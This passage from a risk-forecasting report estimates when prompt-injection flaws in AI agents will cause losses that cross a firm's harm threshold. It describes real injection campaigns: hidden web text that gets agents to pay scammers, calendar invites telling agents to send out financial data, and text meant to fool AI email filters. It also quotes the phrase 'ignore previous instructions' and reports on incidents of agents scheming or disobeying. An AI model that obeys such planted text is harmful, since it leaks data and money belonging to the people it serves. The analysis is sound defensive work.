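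*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of posts on X, reports the fastest growth. The researchers looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They collected 3.4 million posts with screenshots or shared chats, then used one language model to discard irrelevant posts and another to score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, they had 698 "scheming-related" incidents that scored at least 5. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month (October to November 2025) to 319 in the last (February to March 2026). Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

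The comparison with other posts makes it unlikely that growing interest in AI explains the whole rise. But "scheming-related" covers a lot that isn't scheming, including an agent simply disobeying an instruction. Of the 698 incidents, 516 got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. In one of the costliest cases, a stranger talked an agent into transferring about $270,000 in cryptocurrency, which is better described as an attack than as scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse.

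They also say that they can't separate a change in how models behave from wider use of agents or a change in what people post. The number of reports is a product of three things:

**Reported incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents reported**

If agent runs tripled in those months and users became 1.6 times as likely to post a convincing screenshot, reports would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Several popular agent products came out during the study, so a large rise in use is plausible. Whatever caused the increase, extending the trend would be a mistake, because growth of 4.9-fold every four months would mean about 118-fold growth in a year.

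These growth figures give a firm almost no reason to change its estimate of p for its own assistant. They are more useful for forecasting when the press will first report a large loss somewhere in the world, since more runs and more reporting both bring that date closer.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

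Wang and colleagues provide suitable numbers. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, they compared 20 from the AIAAIC repository with 16 from the AI Incident Database and found that six were in both. The two lists together therefore contain 30 different incidents. The AIAAIC list includes six of the 16 incidents in the other list, or 37.5%. If it includes the same proportion of all such incidents, its 20 entries are 37.5% of the total:

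**20 ÷ (6 ÷ 16) = (20 × 16) ÷ 6 ≈ 53**

On this estimate, about 23 incidents are missing from both databases. The lists are very short, so the result is imprecise. One more match would have given an estimated total of 46 incidents, and one fewer would have given 64. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30, the number already seen, to about 72.

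A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more likely to be in the other. Both databases rely on press reports, as does the OECD's monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,705 entries from all three and was able to represent each entry by a media article. Incidents that made headlines are therefore likely to appear in several databases, and all of the databases are likely to miss incidents that no journalist heard of.

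Suppose there were 400 incidents, of which the press covered 40. Each database independently finds half of the covered incidents, so each lists 20, and ten appear in both. Capture-recapture gives (20 × 20) ÷ 10 = 40, which is the number the press covered and leaves out the other 360. Similarly, the estimate of 53 is best read as the number of agent incidents that were public enough for either database to find. If only one in ten incidents becomes that public, the true total is about 530, but the two lists would look the same as if it were 53.

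Some errors could instead make 53 too high. If the databases gave the same event different titles and only one contained "agent", the comparison may have missed a match. Databases that specialise in different regions or kinds of harm would also share fewer entries than independent ones. These effects are probably smaller than the effect of relying on the press, so 53 is more likely to underestimate the total number of incidents than to overestimate it. Kumar and colleagues reject this use of overlap for their own registry, arguing that no one can tell from duplicate reports how many events went undisclosed.

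Searches can also miss incidents that are already in a database. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. That rate implies about 228 missed incidents among all 2,775 unselected entries, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 330. Their 695 incidents would then be about three quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases. This estimate is more reliable than the 53 because it comes from a random sample, but it covers only incidents that someone had recorded.

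### Late reports and silence

Databases add many incidents long after they happen. Of the first 25 entries that Atherton lists for February to April 2026, nine have dates before 2026 and two go back to 2024. Counts for recent periods are therefore incomplete, and counts for older years keep rising. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the database also revises past years.

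Some incident reports arrive late, as insurance claims do, and a forecaster can correct for the delay the way insurers do. Suppose saved copies of a database show 40 agent incidents for one quarter when that quarter ended, and 66 for the same quarter a year later. The count grew by a factor of 1.65 as late reports arrived. If the latest quarter has just ended and shows 50 incidents, the forecaster should expect its count to reach about 83 within a year. Incidents therefore probably rose by about 25% between the two quarters, although the database currently shows a fall from 66 to 50.

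This correction works only if the database's maintainers keep searching in the same way, and they may not. Atherton describes concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and Southeastern Europe for missed incidents, which add old events in batches. Delays probably also vary with the type of harm. The owner of a deleted database may know within minutes, while a company may take months to learn that an agent leaked its contracts. The most recent data will therefore tend to make accidents look more common relative to attacks than they are.

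Correcting for reporting delays cannot recover incidents that nobody reports. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality may prevent developers from sharing what they see at work. They also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. This is partly a matter of definition, since many of those incidents did too little harm to interest a journalist. Their own collection is biased towards technical users who like to post.

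A forecaster can roughly estimate the reporting rate from private records. Suppose several firms in an industry compare records and find that agents have caused them 60 losses, three of which appear in any public database. About 5% of losses then become public, so each public incident represents about 20 losses. With only three matches, the 95% range for that multiplier is about 7 to 58, and firms willing to share their records may not be typical. Large losses are harder to hide, so they need a separate comparison and a smaller multiplier.

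## Estimating when attackers will use a known flaw

In the risk formula, q is the share of an agent's runs that meet a trigger. For accidents, q depends mainly on the work the agent does, but for attacks it depends on whether criminals think the flaw is worth their time, and they may take years to decide that it is. Researchers showed in April 2023 that planted instructions could get data out of ChatGPT. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals were advertising tools for planting such instructions. A forecaster who used last year's q for next year would miss a change like this, so the forecaster also needs to estimate when an attack will become profitable.

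### The break-even point

Suppose a criminal sends emails with planted instructions to many companies. The monthly profit is:

**emails sent × a × p × h × g − cost**

Here a is the share of emails that a vulnerable agent reads, and g is what the criminal gains from each success. The gain can be far smaller than the victim's loss, s. A leaked contract might cost a firm $550,000 but sell for $2,000. In this formula, p and h describe the typical agent that the campaign reaches, which may differ from a particular firm's agent.

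Suppose the criminal sends 10,000 emails a month, agents read one in 100, and one in ten of those agents obeys, so ten agents obey each month. The campaign costs $2,000 a month, of which $150 goes on a tool (the lowest price Proofpoint found) and the rest on labour and sending. Ordinary phishing, which fools people instead of agents, would make a profit of $3,000 for the same effort.

| What typical agents can do | h | Gain per success | Monthly takings | Monthly profit |
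|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | 0.05 | $200 | $100 | −$1,900 |
| Send mail without approval | 0.25 | $400 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Send mail and read contracts | 0.50 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

The criminal keeps phishing until typical agents can read contracts, then switches, even though the models are no easier to fool than before. Real criminals differ in skill and costs, so they wouldn't all switch in the same month, but q could still rise much faster than permissions do.

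If better models halved p, takings in the last row would fall to $5,000, and attacking agents would be no more profitable than phishing. A modest reduction in p can therefore end a campaign, which lowers the risk more than proportionally. Better protection for people, however, makes phishing less profitable and agents more attractive targets.

Someone who mails thousands of companies responds to what most companies' agents can do, so a firm's q can rise even if the firm changes nothing. A criminal who targets one firm responds to the permissions that firm has given its agents, but first has to find out what they are. The forecaster should estimate these two kinds of attack separately.

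A real scam supplies some of the inputs. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a web page that posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tried it with 26 models, four of which paid. If the scammer had subscribed to a tool for $150 a month, 50 payments a month would cover it. That would take about 325 monthly visits by agents able to pay without approval, if the visits were spread evenly over those 26 models. If the same models would pay $300 as readily as $3, about three visits a month would be enough.

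In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that scammers ask for $1 to $5 partly to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, raising an agent's limit from $5 to $500 could increase the scammer's gain up to a hundredfold.

### Planted instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the best count of planted instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials and other harmless matches, they were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

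| Purpose (an instruction can have several) | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these instructions would annoy an agent's owner but do little harm. The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Those and the 13 attempts at data theft make up about 1% of the total. Some of the promotional instructions could also lead an agent to a scam.

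These counts are too low by an unknown amount. The search could miss disguised or non-English wording, and a site can show planted text only to visitors that look like agents. Agents also don't visit pages at random. The scammers Zscaler described filled their pages with search terms so that agents looking for help would find them.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages and found that 5,672 already had planted instructions a year earlier. At least that many such pages existed then, so the total grew at most 1.7-fold over the year. This limit applies only to the kinds of instruction and page that their search could find. The small malicious share could have grown much faster.

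Google measured that share in monthly copies of the same public archive, each with two to three billion pages. It found mostly pranks and attempts to deter AI crawlers or influence search results. Malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, but Google published no counts. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily happen by chance. The few attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the better methods researchers published in 2025.

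Security companies that look for threats find a more hostile mix. In *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, 14.2% of cases involved an attempt to destroy data, and 9.5% involved an attempt to get past an AI content check. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. These figures describe what attackers try, but they can't be used to estimate q because Unit 42 gives shares without totals. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten cases from live sites, including attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys.

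None of these studies identifies an agent's owner who lost money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. The cryptocurrency wallet in Zscaler's payment scam had received money, but the payments were larger than the amount requested on the page, so they may have come from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless states that Zscaler's two campaigns caused financial losses. A forecaster who counted that entry as realised harm would be relying on a sandbox test and on payments of uncertain origin.

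### Planted instructions in mail

Attackers who plant instructions in email mostly aim at security filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, sees in real mail try to make AI security tools pass a harmful message. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes a fake health-insurance email containing a passage of fiction, probably meant to make the filter mistake the email for a creative newsletter. Scammers try similar tricks outside email. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its own platform with hidden text meant to sway its detection systems.

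This choice of target fits the break-even calculation. The only thing a filter can do for a criminal is let a message through, but that is already worth money to anyone who sends phishing emails. Attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were still mostly demonstrations in May 2026, and Sublime Security expected few real ones until such agents became normal. That month, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

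The tools that Proofpoint found for sale would suit attacks on mailbox agents because they generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample invitation contains an instruction for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. Many calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent could read this one before its owner accepts it. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and doubts that agents would process one of the PDF samples as intended. The advertisements show only that someone hopes to sell the tools, and Proofpoint doesn't say how many people have bought them.

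News coverage can make this evidence look stronger than it is. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the tools in July and August, but both relay Proofpoint's research, so a forecaster should count the two articles and the research as one observation.

A firm can measure its current q by searching the emails its agent has already read, including text that a person wouldn't see. If it finds no planted instructions in 150,000 emails, the rule of thumb for zero results (3/n) gives an upper bound on q of one in 50,000, the rate assumed for the invented firm. The search covers only past emails and will miss instructions worded in ways the firm didn't search for.

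### What ordinary software can teach

Security teams have better data on when attackers start exploiting flaws in ordinary software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each publicly listed flaw, the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores daily. EPSS uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to identify features that tend to precede exploitation, such as the type of product and whether anyone has published working attack code.

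A flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether attackers will use it. FIRST compared EPSS with the standard severity scale on data from October 2023. Of all listed flaws, 57% were rated 7 or more out of 10 for severity, and attackers tried to use only 4% of these in the following month. EPSS scored 2.7% of flaws at 10% or more, and attackers tried to use 65% of these. Fixing the EPSS group would have covered 63% of the attacked flaws, compared with 82% for the high-severity group, but would have taken about a twentieth as many fixes.

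The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Prompt injection as a general weakness has neither an identifier nor a complete remedy. EchoLeak did get an identifier, because it was a specific fault in one product that Microsoft could repair. The absence of prompt injection from the catalogue is therefore not evidence that attackers are ignoring it.

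Attackers now move quickly once they take an interest in a software flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reported that about 32% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they became public. But these figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited. FIRST cites research that found 2% to 7% of published flaws are ever exploited, so the five-day average doesn't mean that a new flaw will probably be attacked within a week.

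Some of this carries over to accepted flaws in AI models. Most flaws never attract much crime, and tools for sale are an early sign that one may. The speeds are harder to transfer, for several reasons:

- **A model's flaw often has no version number.** EPSS scores one flaw in one product. Prompt injection affects nearly every model to some degree, and a vendor can retrain a model without telling anyone what changed.
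- **There is often no patch.** A software patch shows attackers what was wrong, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it, but it also shrinks the number of targets. Prompt injection, according to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, isn't a problem that one can "solve" and move on from.
- **The payoff changes after disclosure.** An old software flaw usually becomes less useful as people update. An old flaw in a model can become more useful each time its owner grants a permission.

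It therefore makes more sense to measure how long attackers take to use an accepted flaw from when many agents gain a valuable permission than from when researchers first describe the flaw. Nobody has published times measured this way, so any estimate is a judgement. A forecaster could use a range from a few weeks, if criminals already have suitable tools, to a few years.

The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, show why a working attack and a mass attack need separate forecasts. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and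 others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

A forecast of a working attack within a week would have been right, but available reports suggest that a forecast of mass attacks within five days would have been wrong. Fearing mass attacks could still have been reasonable, because patches and limits on access may have prevented them. Records of forecasts should therefore note whether each one assumed that defenders would act. The owner of an agent with an accepted flaw usually can't install a complete fix, but can temporarily restrict access, as the BBC did.

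### Why there have been few large losses

There are two plausible explanations for why prompt injection has caused few large publicly known losses. Attackers may find the flaw unattractive because it is unreliable and people are easier to fool. Or they may be willing to use it, but few agents have had permissions that make an attack profitable. Both explanations involve the same break-even calculation, but they lead to different forecasts. If the flaw itself is unattractive, a firm can widen its agent's permissions without drawing many more attacks. If limited permissions were the obstacle, q will rise as agents gain more of them.

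Proofpoint leans towards the first explanation. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change methods while targeting people still works. But it also expects more attacks as the number of suitable AI applications grows, which is closer to the second explanation. Payment tools for agents have existed since at least January 2025, so criminals have had some time to respond, though probably few agents hold real money.

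The second explanation fits the choice of targets better. Criminals already use planted text against filters, where success benefits them immediately, and an agent that held cryptocurrency lost about $270,000 when a stranger persuaded it to make a transfer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint says the impact "scales with AI privilege" and rates a browser AI that can only summarise as low-risk. The evidence favours permissions as the main obstacle, though not by enough to ignore the alternative. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, in which case they are less rare than they seem.

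A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the estimate of q. Suppose the invented firm puts a 60% chance on the permissions explanation and, if that explanation is right, a 50% chance on attacks becoming profitable during 2029. That gives a 30% chance of a jump in q. If the jump is tenfold and lasts all year, the expected loss rises from $350,000 to about $1.3 million. This is an average of two cases, so the firm should also consider the expected loss in each, which is $350,000 without the jump and $3.5 million with it.

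Someone would have to count attempts instead of losses to tell the explanations apart. When agents gain permissions, losses rise even if attackers don't respond, because the same planted instructions do more damage, while attempts should rise only if attackers do respond. Comparing firms whose agents have different permissions would not be enough, since a criminal may send the same email to all of them.

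A better test would compare planted instructions before and after a change that affects millions of agents at once, such as a popular assistant gaining the power to pay without approval. If a lack of permissions was holding attackers back, instructions to make payments should become more common over the following months, both in number and as a share of all planted instructions. If they don't, even though agents obey them about as often as before, the flaw is probably less attractive to criminals than critics fear. Google already repeats its scan on successive copies of the web archive, so it could run much of this test by publishing monthly counts of planted instructions by the type of action requested.

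## Combining the estimates into a date

Multiplying the factors in the risk formula gives today's expected loss. The crossing date also depends on how fast each factor is changing, because wider use and new permissions raise the loss while better models lower it.

This example uses a second invented firm, an online travel company whose agents answer customers' emails and change their bookings. The agents make 200,000 runs a year. One run in 10,000 includes a planted instruction, the agent obeys one in ten of these instructions, a quarter of those cases end in harm, and each harmful event costs $100,000 on average. The company therefore expects one harmful event every two years and a loss of $50,000 a year. Its management set the harm threshold at an expected loss of $400,000 a year.

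### Competing growth rates

Suppose the number of runs doubles every four months, while new versions of the model halve p every six months. Over a year, runs grow eightfold and p falls to a quarter, so the expected loss doubles. It has to double three times to get from $50,000 to $400,000, which takes three years.

It is easiest to do this calculation in doublings:

**years to threshold = doublings needed ÷ (yearly doublings of N, q, h and s combined − yearly halvings of p)**

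The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present loss. The risk grows when exposure, the reach of the agent's permissions and the cost of each event together grow faster than the vendor reduces the flaw. Otherwise, the company never crosses the threshold.

| Case | Present loss | Net doublings a year | Time to $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs double every 4 months, p halves every 6 | $50,000 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 years |
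| p stops improving | $50,000 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 year |
| A new permission quadruples s at the start | $200,000 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 year |
| Both of these changes | $200,000 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 4 months |
| Runs double every 5 months | $50,000 | 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 | 7.5 years |
| Runs double every 6 months | $50,000 | 2 − 2 = 0 | Never |

The last two rows show how sensitive the date is to small errors. Misjudging the doubling time by one month moves the crossing date from three years away to seven and a half, because net growth is a small difference between two large numbers. A halving of p every six months is also near the favourable end of what tests on the leading developers' models support.

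Exposure also cannot keep doubling every four months indefinitely. After three years the company's agents would be making 102 million runs a year. A pilot that spreads through a very large business could conceivably reach that number, but the doubling could not continue for much longer. Exposure is easy to measure, though, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers read it directly from usage data, such as the number of calls to the model.

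After those three years, the vendor could say that the chance of harm per run had fallen 64-fold, from one in 400,000 to one in 25.6 million, while the company could say that harmful events had risen from one every two years to four a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in European law, where a system can look low-risk if risk means the chance of harm in a single interaction and high-risk if it means the chance of any harm during the year.

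### Ranges and a simulation

Small errors in the inputs move the date a lot, so each input needs a range. People find it easiest to give a most likely value with a lowest and a highest. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues fit such answers about quantities to a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the travel company's finance team thinks a harmful event will most likely cost $60,000 but could cost from $20,000 to $340,000, the mean is $100,000, so multiplying everyone's most likely values together would understate the expected loss.

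Each input below takes one of three values, so the example is small enough to check in a spreadsheet. A real forecast would draw each input from a continuous distribution.

| Input | Low-risk value (25%) | Middle value (50%) | High-risk value (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss today | $12,500 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Doublings of exposure a year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Halvings of p a year | 2 | 1 | 0 |

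The company may also let its agents pay refunds, which would quadruple the average loss. It puts a 25% chance on doing this in month 12, 25% on month 24 and 50% on never doing it. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Draw a value for each input at random, using these probabilities.
2. Calculate the expected loss month by month, quadrupling it from the month in which the refund permission arrives.
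3. Record the month in which the loss first reaches $400,000, or record "never".
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how many runs have crossed by each date.

| Period | Chance that the company has crossed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 30% |
| Within 2 years | 50% |
| Within 3 years | 68% |
| Within 5 years | 72% |
| Never | 28% |

These probabilities are exact, and ten thousand random draws would usually come within a percentage point of them. With the middle values and no refund permission, the loss doubles every year and crosses the threshold in three years, as in the first calculation. The simulation gives an even chance of crossing within two years because the refund permission can only bring the date forward. "Never" covers the runs in which p falls at least as fast as exposure grows and the refund permission isn't enough to reach the threshold. That probability depends on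 the vendor improving the model at that pace indefinitely, so it is the least trustworthy number in the table.

A forecaster can find out which input matters most by fixing each one at its extreme values and letting the others vary.

| Input, from its low-risk to its high-risk value | Chance of crossing within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss today | 2% to 77% | 50% to 83% |
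| Growth of exposure | 14% to 48% | 30% to 97% |
| Improvement in p | 14% to 48% | 30% to 97% |
| Refund permission (never, or in month 12) | 20% to 61% | 59% to 77% |

Which input matters most depends on how far ahead the company is looking. Over one year, it is the estimate of today's loss, followed by the refund decision, so the company should spend its money on testing its present agents. Over three years, the two growth rates matter most, and measuring today's p more accurately would help much less.

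The simulation draws the inputs independently, which may be wrong. Better models resist more attacks and also lead companies to use agents for more work, so exposure may grow fastest when p falls fastest. If the two always moved together, the loss would double once a year in every run. The even-odds date would still be two years away, but the chance of never crossing would fall from 28% to zero. A forecaster who isn't sure whether two inputs are linked should run the simulation both ways.

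Reporting the whole table is better than reporting only its median. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring the risks of AI systems, gives the median and the 90th percentile of its simulated scores, and flags systems whose scores vary widely even when the average is moderate. This is good practice, but *CORTEX* also calls the median the most probable outcome, which it may not be in a skewed distribution. The travel company's median is two years, for example, but the most likely single year for crossing is the first.

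### Updating on a quiet year

Suppose a year passes without a harmful event. The usual way to update a rate of rare events combines a gamma distribution, which describes what the forecaster believed beforehand, with a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each number of events at a given rate. The arithmetic is simple because a gamma belief behaves like a record of past events:

**updated rate = (prior events + new events) ÷ (prior runs + new runs)**

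The travel company expected one harmful event in 400,000 runs, or 2.5 per million. If it gives that belief the same weight as observing one event in 400,000 runs, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from about 0.13 to 7.5 per million. A year of 200,000 runs with no harmful events lowers the estimate to 1 ÷ 600,000, or 1.7 per million. One harmful event in that year would have raised it to 2 ÷ 600,000, or 3.3 per million.

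| Runs in the quiet year | Updated rate per million runs | Fall in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.4 | 83% |

A quiet year, with no harmful events, provides very little evidence about the true rate if there were only 20,000 runs, because the company expected only a 5% chance of an event. Even with 200,000 runs, the chance of a quiet year was 61% if the company's estimate was right and 37% if the true rate was twice as high. The one-third fall in the estimated rate would delay the crossing by about seven months at one net doubling a year. If exposure quadruples in the following year and p stays the same, the company should still expect 1.3 harmful events, up from 0.5 in the quiet year.

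The size of the fall also depends on how confident the company was. If it had given its belief the same weight as seeing four events in 1.6 million runs, the same quiet year would have lowered the estimate by only 11%. The company should choose this weight before the year begins, since someone who wants to grant the refund permission will be tempted to choose it afterwards to get a lower estimate.

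Poisson counts assume that events arrive independently at a steady rate, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers learn from their failures. When attacks come in clusters, a quiet year is weaker evidence of low risk than the formula implies, because the next campaign may not have started yet.

The quiet year also provides no evidence about refunds if the agents couldn't pay them that year. The company can reuse what it learned about how often agents meet and obey planted instructions, but it needs new estimates of h and s. *agent-risk* (2026) addresses the general problem of estimating a changed agent's losses from the old agent's records. The old records are useful only where they cover what the changed agent will do.

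*AI is reshaping cyber risk*, from the cyber insurer Resilience, reports that the biggest AI attacks of the first half of 2026 didn't appear in the insurer's claims, although AI was making phishing and similar tricks much more effective. This quiet period covers far more exposure than one company's half-year would. For accepted flaws, though, the relevant exposure is the number of clients whose agents held valuable permissions. If few did, even an insurer's quiet period is weak evidence.

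### Large losses and shared failures

If the travel company's average loss is $100,000, it might lose roughly that amount every time, or it might usually lose much less and occasionally lose millions. Insurers often describe the second pattern with a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the size of a loss always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number. If that number is 2.3 (a tail exponent of 1.2) and the average loss is $100,000, the median loss is only $30,000. One event in 136 costs more than $1 million, and these events make up 44% of the expected loss.

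The company can't learn this from its own records. At one harmful event every two years, it would wait about 270 years for a loss above $1 million. Even with ten recorded losses, there would be an 84% chance that none exceeded $500,000. In that case, they would average around $50,000, half the true figure. The company can't measure the exponent either, and the result depends heavily on it. If doubling the loss divided the chance by four instead of 2.3, and the average loss stayed the same, losses above $1 million would make up only 5% of the expected loss. The forecaster should therefore estimate the shape of the tail from larger data sets, such as those on data breaches, and try several exponents.

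When agents share a model, many small losses at once can also add up to a large one. Stein warns that one bad update could cause failures across a sector, and notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical institutions depend on a few models.

Suppose the travel company has reached its threshold and can either spread its agents across many models, so that failures are independent, or run them all on one better model. Using the single model halves the number of independent failures but adds a 2% chance each year of a shared failure that causes 100 harmful events at once.

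| | Many models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate harmful events a year, at $100,000 each | 4 | 2 |
| Expected cost of shared failures a year | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Median year | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| One-in-100 year | $900,000 | $10.2 million |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | $1.0 million | $10.3 million |

The single model looks better in 49 years out of 50, so a company that judged by experience would probably choose it. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the company could survive losing $10 million. Spreading agents over several models adds less safety than the table suggests, because planted instructions that work on one model often work on others. It also requires the company to keep up with several vendors' updates.

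The last row is a measure that financial risk managers call conditional value at risk (CVaR). *agent-risk* allows it as an alternative to the mean or the probability of a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* combines the mean and CVaR to score a record of an agent's actions, giving 60% of the weight to the average risk of all the actions and 40% to the average risk of the riskiest fifth. Other weights are possible, but giving the tail some weight is sensible for anyone who couldn't pay for the worst year.

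### Published risk models

No published model estimates when an accepted flaw in an agent will cross a harm threshold. The closest work estimates how much AI helps criminals. Its methods are more useful than its numbers for forecasting when accepted flaws become dangerous, because in that forecast AI is the attacker's target rather than the tool.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed example in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities for each step the attack needs.

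The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, then asked how each would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, in which criminals hold small businesses' data to ransom. They worked alone, discussed their estimates, then revised them. With up to ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one scenario could require 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

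A simulation combined the answers by drawing every factor from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's high estimate of attackers stayed with their high estimate of damage. Drawing each factor from a different expert would have averaged away much of the disagreement.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four main factors drove the increase in all seven, and none accounted for most of the uncertainty. The ranges widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The estimated damage was higher still for AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the researchers used. Given how far models have advanced since October 2025, the higher estimate is probably more relevant now.

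AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and less lopsided than those in the baseline, and that alone lowers the mean. Part of the fall therefore came from the shape of the ranges rather than from any belief about AI.

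Simulated experts also disagreed with people in the one scenario that both estimated. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures. A language model used to fill in missing inputs will probably be least reliable for N and s, which have no natural upper limit.

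GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has used expert estimates for larger disasters. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, it asked experts what would happen if AI that could help build data-destroying worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. This kind of conditional question suits permissions well. The travel company could ask its own experts for the chance of a $5 million loss next year with and without the refund permission.

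History gives even less guidance for some disasters. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks on the US power grid. A catastrophe there would be a week-long blackout, approximately, for around 100 million people, some 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Any estimate of its probability comes almost entirely from reasoning about the steps involved.

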